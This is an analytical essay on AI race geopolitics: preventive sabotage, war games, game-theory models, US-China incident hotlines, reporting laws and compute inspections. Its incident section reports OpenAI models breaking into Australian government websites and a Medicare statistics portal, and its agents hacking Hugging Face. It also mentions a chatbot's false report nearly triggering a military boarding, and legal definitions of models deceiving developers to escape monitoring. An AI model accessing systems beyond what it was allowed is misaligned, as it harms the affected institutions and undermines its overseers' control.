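The evidence so far suggests that China's leaders are not preparing for a sudden defeat. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect one and instead foresee gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) contrasts an American bet on the most capable models with a Chinese bet on adoption and scale.

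Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. Intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so China could be ready to sabotage American projects before its leaders saw a need to. Public statements would not reveal such preparations.

American leaders have talked more openly about a race. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump's statement that whoever wins AI wins. China therefore has good grounds to think the United States is racing, but seems less convinced that losing would be a disaster. Many American strategists think it would be, but their country is ahead.

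This mismatch probably makes sabotage less likely for now, but that depends on beliefs that could change quickly. If Chinese leaders put the loss from an American superintelligence at 20, the threshold for sabotage with small downsides and an even chance of later warning is 0.67. If an event raised their estimate of the loss to 100, the threshold would fall to 0.18 without any new evidence that an American project was close. The cryptographic discoveries announced in December 2026 might have moved opinion in that direction, since American models had found weaknesses that matter to national security.

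Mazarr accepts that a single, obvious threshold could change Chinese views, but he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. Other RAND researchers are also fairly reassuring. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that raise or lower the pressure for a preventive attack. A later RAND newsletter summarised an article by Burdette and three colleagues on six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and Why It Probably Won't".

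### Whether faster progress would be safer

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents differing views on whether speed is part of the danger. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when states cannot judge one another's capabilities, intentions or limits. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster and more open progress would shorten that period, and once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and see how a rival might interpret their actions.

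Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is dangerous. He says companies in a close race cut corners on safety and security, citing shorter testing periods before model releases. A state that thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces might also feel it had to strike first.

Kreps's argument depends on how much the yearly risk rises when progress is faster. In an invented example, if each of fifteen ambiguous years carried a 2 per cent chance of a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one would be 26 per cent. Shortening the period to five years would lower it to 10 per cent if the yearly risk stayed the same. But if faster progress tripled the yearly risk to 6 per cent, the total would be 27 per cent, so the shorter period would bring no benefit.

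Kreps's case for speed also assumes moderate transparency, in which governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring energy use. In the model, these measures raise w and faster progress lowers it, so openness may account for most of the stability she expects. The volume's editors ask whether a race would make such openness less likely. Kreps acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could fall behind one that hides it.

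Kreps and Brundage also expected very different timetables. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, although systems with some of its properties might come sooner. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, and they will have little time to build the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on.

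## What do models and exercises show about deciding with little time?

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop a rival that seemed close to superintelligence, so researchers have studied the decision through role-playing exercises and mathematical models of how rational states would act in an AI race. In the exercises, players who thought a rival could gain a lasting lead were more willing to skip normal checks, and losing teams sometimes attacked. The models' results conflict on whether fear of a shared catastrophe would slow the race, mainly because the models begin at different stages of it.

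### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. In the first turn, intelligence agencies told them that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked for the government's support.

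The players had to judge whether China's timetable was believable and whether the company was right about its own system. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would only be possible if the government cut short its normal procedures.

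Cutting procedures short does add to effective warning time. In the earlier hypothetical case of a rival 12 months from a decisive AI system, dropping the three months of checking would raise the time to spare from one month to four, but remove the step most likely to expose a false alarm. The players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. Faster assessment would be a safer way to save the same time.

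Players gave nearly opposite advice in response to the same intelligence report, depending on what they already believed. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those most worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

These runs can't establish that short deadlines make officials aggressive. The players formed their own views of how much time they had, and someone who already favours a tough response may be inclined to think time is short. Six runs are also very few. If only 61 per cent of such groups would give a particular piece of advice, all six groups would still give it about one time in twenty.

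Two Moonshots is part of a larger series of exercises. Girven wrote for RAND that the series had included 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios by the time the first report came out, and that its aim was "not prediction but preparedness". RAND has since run hundreds of sessions, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. CNAS recommended an exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, which would more directly test the decision to strike.

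### Intelligence Rising

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams compete to build "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Usually two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team picks two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others will do, and it can keep some choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results. A team that builds radically transformative AI must roll dice to find out whether the system is safe.

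Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacker was usually a government allied with a domestic company, and they typically launched a joint cyber operation to halt or steal the leader's research. Some conflicts became military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

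War never improved the outcome of an exercise. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the remaining teams a strong reason to deploy their systems in a hurry. The Chinese team attacked more often when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. This fits the argument behind MAIM that states have reason to fear a rival's failure as well as its success.

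Late negotiations usually failed. When teams reached a hasty agreement, some often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the last minutes of the game. Teams had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification.

The facilitators also noticed that building up military power was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this was because teams built up military power in public but could build up cyber power in secret. A successful theft in the final turn could change the order of the race immediately, leaving the other teams almost no time to respond.

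Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, an earlier version of the paper, that running the games had greatly increased their concern about a direct military conflict over AI. But the three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may cause bias. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so the exact number meant by "quite a few" is unknown. Most groups came from circles already interested in AI and its risks.

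The setting may also encourage attacks. A game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, and players don't suffer the consequences of a war they start. The games are good evidence that well-informed people can persuade themselves to attack a rival who is about to win, but poor evidence of how often real governments would do so. The historical rarity of preemptive wars is a better guide.

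### When both sides would share the catastrophe

Many people expect that a large enough danger would make both sides in an AI race slow down. David Tan, a finance researcher, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026, that it might not. In his model, two states race to deploy AGI. The leader, the state that deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. If the system is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

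leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state does better by deploying first whenever V is greater than I / [(1 − 2S)π], regardless of D.

As an invented example, suppose deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 30, the winner takes all of it (S = 0), and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

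| Cost of the catastrophe to each state (D) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Gain from going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | −20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | −186 | −200 | 14 |

Both states expect to lose whatever happens, but each loses 14 less by going first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states expect to lose but still do better by going first the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a greater danger makes the region larger. The chance of a catastrophe also matters, because a state wins no prize if its system is unsafe. If the chance of safety falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the prize has to be worth 25 instead of 12.5 before going first is the better choice.

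Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state in a stable standoff avoids catastrophe by waiting. With the same figures, but with π as the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the prize needed to justify a strike rises from 37.5 to 262.5 as D rises from 100 to 1,000. The contrast depends on both sides having a second-strike capability. If neither does, as with Wohlstetter's gunmen, waiting does not guarantee survival and the nuclear case looks more like Tan's race.

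A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 60 per cent. The gain from going first rises from 14 to 34 when D is 100, and to 214 when D is 1,000. At either value of D, the state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to keep the rival from deploying. Tan therefore expects that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up.

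Tan also thinks that verification, which calms the race while it shows that a rival is far behind, could destabilize the race's last stage. Proof that a rival is about to succeed would give the trailing state a reason to deploy its own system before it is safe. Tan's equations have no term for what each side knows about the other, so this is a plausible guess more than a result. The argument also holds only if the trailing state has a system ready to deploy. Without one, that state could only sabotage its rival, attack or give in.

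Tan's main remedy for this last stage is to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, guaranteeing the follower 40 per cent of the prize would raise the prize needed to justify going first from 12.5 to 62.5. With a prize that large, deployment is worthwhile even after counting both states' losses. He also suggests making a developer forfeit a large deposit if it deploys without a safety certificate. But full protection would require a deposit of twice D, which he accepts is impossible for a global catastrophe.

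### When neither side has started to race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and spend less on safety. The winner gets a payoff of A and the other country gets B. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c, representing dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

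In an invented example, A is 100 and B is 20. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one accelerates, it has a 70 per cent chance. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| Shared cost (c) | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | 14 |

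When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When the cost is 30, neither gains by being the first to break a mutual restraint. The general condition for stable restraint is:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

Here x is the chance that a cautious country beats one that accelerates. The shared cost only has to exceed the part of the first-mover advantage that a country gains by accelerating. In the example that part is 0.2 × 80 = 16, much less than the full advantage of 80.

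This result seems to contradict Tan's, but the two models agree once a race has started. If the rival is accelerating, joining in beats holding back by 16 in both rows of the table (50 against 34, and 30 against 14). The shared cost cancels out here too. Tan attributes the different results to timing. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model choose before the race, while the states in his model decide whether to deploy when the rival is already racing.

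How much restraint is possible therefore depends on what each government believes about the other. With the payoffs in the table and a shared cost of 30, holding back is the better choice only if a government thinks there is less than a 47 per cent chance that its rival is accelerating. If the shared cost is 100, the limit rises to 84 per cent. A greater shared danger can make a government more willing to hold back when the evidence is ambiguous, as long as it still thinks the rival may be holding back. But a false alarm could start a race by pushing a government's estimate past the limit.

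Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI, and gain something from ordinary progress in the meantime. When the shared cost is 10, restraint is stable only if it has a higher payoff than accelerating in the rounds before AGI arrives. The difference must be at least 0.67 per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and at least 6 if the chance is 50 per cent. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but they would have to detect the cheating, and the threat is weak if AGI may arrive before they can carry it out.

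### Sabotage and preemptive strikes

Neither of these models allows a state to attack its rival's programme. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives the United States and China that option. In its basic game, both countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. MAIM, by contrast, assumes that the threat of sabotage would usually be enough to deter a rival.

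Root then adds repeated rounds, the option of a preemptive strike and powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes competition and instability worse. Abraham and colleagues, however, found that repeated rounds can help countries cooperate, so the effect of repetition depends on what countries can gain in each round and whether they expect the game to go on. Root finds that cooperation to limit the spread of AGI may become possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

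### Whether the winner takes everything

The models leave out much of the uncertainty that makes warnings hard to judge. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the risks and rewards, and Tan's basic model gives both states the same chance of building a safe system. Neither model includes false alarms or a rival that hides its progress. Because the results show how incentives would work if governments understood their situation, they may make the decision look easier than it would be.

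The most important assumption is how much the loser gets. In Tan's example, giving the follower a quarter of the prize doubles how much the prize must be worth before going first is worthwhile, from 12.5 to 25. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, raising the second country's payoff from 20 to 70 cuts the benefit of accelerating from 16 to 6, so a shared cost of 10 is enough to keep restraint stable.

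The evidence for a single winner is mixed. In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reached the most advanced AI in the final turn. Anthropic and OpenAI's separate codebreaking discoveries also suggest that leads can be short, at least between American companies. Tan assumes that the first state to deploy a safe AGI would dominate its rival in every field, which is possible if progress is sudden enough.

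Abraham and colleagues also think it possible that Chinese leaders expect to do well by adopting AGI after someone else develops it. If so, those leaders have less reason to race or to attack an American project. American officials who assume that China also sees a winner-takes-all race would then overestimate the chance that it is accelerating, and could start racing against a rival that was holding back.

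## Can hotlines, notifications and incident reports give earlier warning about AI?

A government that is holding back on AI could try to reassure its rival by saying so, but a government that was secretly racing would send the same message. Messages are therefore poor evidence about a capability its owner wants to hide. In 2026 American companies told Washington about flaws in widely used cryptography, and Washington told London, but a hotline would have given neither government a reason to tell Beijing. Messages are more useful after a confusing event, such as a computer intrusion that could be an attack or an accident, because the sender may know what happened and want the other side to know too.

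### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting.

In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose joint work informs official talks, urged both governments to prepare for an AI emergency. They warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation, which could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). A few days later the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that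 could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

The governments announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the White House text to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence". President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superintelligence.

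Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the US-China dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry says the first round took place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The officials who negotiate tariffs are therefore also discussing AI accidents, although a suspected cyberattack would quickly involve the military and intelligence agencies. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

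*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent described the plans. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help warn of new AI capabilities, because a government can better interpret a rival's published test results if it runs the same tests itself.

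Neither government has explained publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's concern in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

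The criteria are also politically sensitive. Wang Zhiyuan (2026) writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that the two sides disagree about who decides what counts as a serious national security threat. China wants equal terms and does not want one side to set the threshold alone. Wang also notes that the channel is for crashes, not for the race itself.

The nuclear risk reduction centres are an obvious model. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks the two presidents could follow it if they avoid its limitations. Unlike the AI channel, the centres had the advantage of treaties that specified exactly which launches and movements their staff had to report, and when.

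Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that, unlike the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, this one did not appear in a written statement. Neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

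### Two incidents in 2026

Wang retells a CNN report about a false alarm that AI caused that spring, during the war with Iran. American intelligence analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found that it did not hold up, and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources, but the Pentagon declined to comment. Because CNN published the story two days before the September talks, Wang suspects that the near miss led to the channel. Neither government has confirmed a link.

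A hotline probably would not have prevented the false alarm. The Americans did not know their report was wrong, so they had no incident to announce. They could have asked Beijing about the cargo, but Beijing would have denied the claim whether or not it was true. A hotline would have been more useful if troops had boarded the ship, because Washington could then have explained its mistake before China decided how to respond.

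The second case is better documented because OpenAI has admitted it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without authorisation while looking up answers to questions about Australia. One got into non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

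OpenAI discovered the breaches in mid-August, during a review it began after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a generic inbox. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company waited because it wanted to give a full account. Australians learned of the breach only when their prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it about two weeks later. On 1 October, OpenAI told officials in New South Wales about another June incident, in which a model had collected unpublished fire statistics, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

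Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. China would have more reason to suspect one if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese government network. Suppose Chinese officials discover such an intrusion and think there is an even chance that Washington ordered it. The table uses invented figures to show how their estimate would change depending on what they hear.

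| What Chinese officials hear | Chance of this if it was an accident | Chance of this if it was an attack | New estimate that it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report before they complain | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| An explanation only after they complain | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| Nothing, though the company would know by now | 10% | 95% | 90% |
| Nothing, and the company may not have noticed yet | 100% | 95% | 49% |

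An early report is convincing because an attacker would seldom alert its victim. It is the only message in the table that brings the estimate below the 30 per cent strike threshold, given the costs used earlier and no prospect of later warning. An explanation given after a complaint changes the estimate little, since an attacker would offer one too.

A reliable channel would also make silence more alarming. The alarm would be useful if the silent party were attacking, but dangerous if a company had not noticed what its own models did. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Australian activity. It says its present monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff at once. Such monitoring might improve a future hotline more than any rule about who answers it.

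### Whether anyone answers

The United States and China have had crisis lines for decades, but the lines have often failed during the two countries' worst crises. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. American diplomats struggled to reach anyone in authority, and about 12 hours passed before a senior Chinese diplomat met the American ambassador. The leaders' hotline already existed, but it played no part in resolving the crisis. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

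China refused an American call after the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and its defence ministry said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Beijing had already cancelled several military talks in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The two countries did not agree to restore them until November 2023. Chinese officials grant contact as a reward and refuse it as a punishment, so a hotline is least reliable when relations are worst. Some also fear that a dependable hotline would encourage American ships and aircraft to take more risks near China.

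Hotlines have sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Milley later told the Senate that he had wanted to assure Li that no attack was coming. Nobody can prove that the calls prevented anything, but they reached the right person, and there had been no collision or shootdown to make answering look like weakness.

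An AI incident would probably resemble the Milley calls if the sender reported it privately and early. If the victim had already made a public accusation, it would be more like the balloon incident, and leaders might refuse to talk. A channel whose staff exchange routine messages every week would be more likely to survive such a dispute than one that officials use only in emergencies.

### Reporting laws at home

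The US government can't warn the Chinese government about an accident that the company involved has not reported. California and New York have passed laws that should help, though neither state wrote its law to inform foreign governments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting limit. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual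 revenue, according to the payments publication The Paypers.

These deadlines would have made a modest difference in Australia. If the first breach happened in mid-June, Australian officials heard about it 87 days later, because OpenAI took 61 days to discover it and another 26 to report it. A 15-day limit on reporting would have cut the total to 76 days, and a 72-hour limit to 64. But the breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have been a critical incident under California's definition. Even if it had been, the company would have reported it to California rather than Australia.

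A foreign government would learn very little directly from these laws. California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Chinese analysts might learn from a summary that American models had escaped their developers' control several times, but not which companies or models were involved. They would learn more from the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, which describe the capabilities a company considers dangerous. The laws could still matter abroad because the California office may pass reports to the federal government, which could then use the channel to Beijing.

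Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants the group's members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it.

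The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and Russia are all members. But its declarations are not legally binding, and it works by consensus, so Trump's rejection of global AI regulation is a serious obstacle. Governments would more easily accept a promise to notify any country whose systems a model has entered than a general duty to disclose risks. Such a promise would have covered the Australian breaches, and a government could keep it without revealing much about the model.

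### Advance notice of training runs

More ambitiously, governments could give notice of very large AI training runs, following the example of the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches.

Some governments have already made companies provide such information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps), but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither rule provided for sharing this information with rival governments.

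An AI company would probably notify its own government of a training run, and that government would send the rival a shorter notice. The shorter notice might give the run's approximate size, starting month and expected length, the tests planned before anyone uses the model, and whether the company intends the model to do AI research.

Such notices could add a good deal of warning time. In the earlier invented example, a government responded four months too late to a six-month run. A truthful notice on the first day would remove the five months the government spent detecting the run and leave one month to spare. Notice a month before the run began would leave two months.

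The first difficulty is choosing which training runs to announce. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use a third of that. The table applies these assumptions to two data centres described earlier, Colossus 2 in Tennessee and Huawei's site at Horinger, with each site devoted entirely to one run.

| Size of training run | Time at Colossus 2 | Time at Horinger |
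|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 3 days | 6 weeks |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1 month | 14 months |
| 10²⁸ operations | 10 months | 12 years |

A threshold of 10²⁶ could produce so many American notices that nobody in Beijing would read them carefully. A threshold of 10²⁸ would cover only exceptional American runs, but it would exempt any run China could complete at Horinger in a reasonable time. China could agree to a threshold that affected only the United States, but Washington would have little reason to accept it.

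A notification system could also mislead even if every notice were truthful. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁶ in two years and could fall below the threshold. A laboratory could also make rapid progress by having thousands of copies of an existing model do research, with no large training run to announce. But notice of a run ten times larger than any before might alarm a rival even if the model were an ordinary commercial product.

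Cheating on notices of AI training runs would be easier than cheating on notices of missile launches. Satellites detect every long-range launch, so an unannounced one stands out and notices under the 1988 agreement are easy to confirm. Satellites can't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. A developer could split a run into smaller stages or say nothing, and its rival might never know. Without some means of checking, notices would therefore be least accurate about the most important runs.

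The strongest objection is that notices help an enemy. A saboteur who knew the place and date of a run would know where to strike and when damage would hurt the developer most. In the strike-threshold model, that would lower C for a rival considering sabotage. The size of a run is also a commercial secret, because competitors who know it can compare it with the finished model and estimate how good the developer's methods are.

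Governments could reduce both risks by leaving out the site, giving only the month, and reporting size within a broad band. Large data centres are visible from space anyway, so the site is less secret than the schedule. American companies would still disclose more than Chinese ones, since they have more computing power and would pass any shared threshold more often. Schelling's padlock argument makes this imbalance somewhat less worrying, because China would have less reason to act on a rumour if it had better information. But a Congress already worried about Chinese companies copying American models would probably see the notices as further help to China.

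Notices are easier to justify if governments do not expect them to reveal secret projects. Routine messages would give officials on both sides a reason to talk every month, practice in understanding each other's terms, and a named person to call when something goes wrong. They would also give companies an accepted way to reassure a nervous rival about a large but harmless training run. Incident reports should probably come first, because they reveal fewer secrets and both governments have already agreed to them in principle.

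## Can inspections give earlier warning about AI?

A government can leave a secret training run out of its notices, and its rival may never find out. Nuclear arms control relies on inspections to deal with the same problem. Several research groups have worked out how inspectors might check AI programmes. Inspectors inside a known data centre could probably detect forbidden work months before spies did. They would be much worse at finding small hidden sites, and the inspections that governments could start soonest would also expose the most secrets.

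### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

To decide how often its inspectors must visit, the IAEA starts from the amount of material in a bomb. It calls this amount a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent.

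The agency then estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built the secret plants it needs, tested the process and finished every other part of the weapon. Detection counts as timely if it happens within a target time based on these estimates. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the following figures.

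| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

A state that took weapons-grade metal just after an inspection could therefore finish the parts about three weeks before the deadline for detecting the loss. Even where the goal matches the conversion time, other governments would have no time to check, decide and act before the parts were ready. The goals probably work mainly by deterrence, because a state that expects discovery within weeks would face the consequences with one or two weapons at most.

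Inspectors can also make mistakes. The IAEA designs its accounting checks to have either a 90 or a 20 per cent chance of detecting a loss, depending on the case, and usually keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. An honest state that went through twenty checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The agency therefore investigates a discrepancy before drawing a conclusion. If a state keeps inspectors out, the IAEA treats the refusal as a possible sign of cheating.

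### What AI inspectors could check

An AI agreement would probably limit computing power, much as nuclear agreements limit uranium. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for such agreements and divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. Most of the proposed measures concern the third task. They expect inspectors to fail first at finding existing chips, because dangerous AI may come to need less computing power, and smaller sites are easier to hide.

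The IAEA's 2022 glossary lists the same nuclear quantities as the 2001 edition, but an AI limit, such as a threshold for training notices, would become less effective as algorithms improved.

| Method | What it would detect | How soon | Does it exist? | How a state could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Before anyone uses new chips | Sales records do, but no international register | Smuggling, false records, chips bought before the count |
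| Inspecting data centres | Forbidden training at a known site | Days to weeks, with resident inspectors | The basic methods do | Hidden sites, or training disguised as other work |
| Chips that prove how their owner used them | Forbidden work on those chips | Almost at once | No | Tampering, or a flaw planted in the design |
| AI inspectors that report only a verdict | Breaches in code, records or models | As soon as they have access | Not for use between rival states | False records, a weaker model, or tricking the inspector |

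New chips are the easiest to count, because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the chips. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each chip to its data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Its search for the largest data centres has located only 15 per cent of the total. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a US-Chinese agreement called Plan A, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. On Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, nearly three times as many as Cottier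 and Bye estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger. The group is still very uncertain about what a secret project could do, according to *Additional research for Plan A*.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. On the earlier assumption that each chip does about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 10-megawatt site would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed again falls by two-thirds a year, the same site could train an equally good model in about four months if it started a year from now, or about six weeks if it started in two years.

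A state could also spread a training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would take tens of thousands of separate installations, with technicians travelling between them, so somebody would probably talk. If each person who knew had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting the project within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 92 per cent with 500 people but only 22 per cent with 50.

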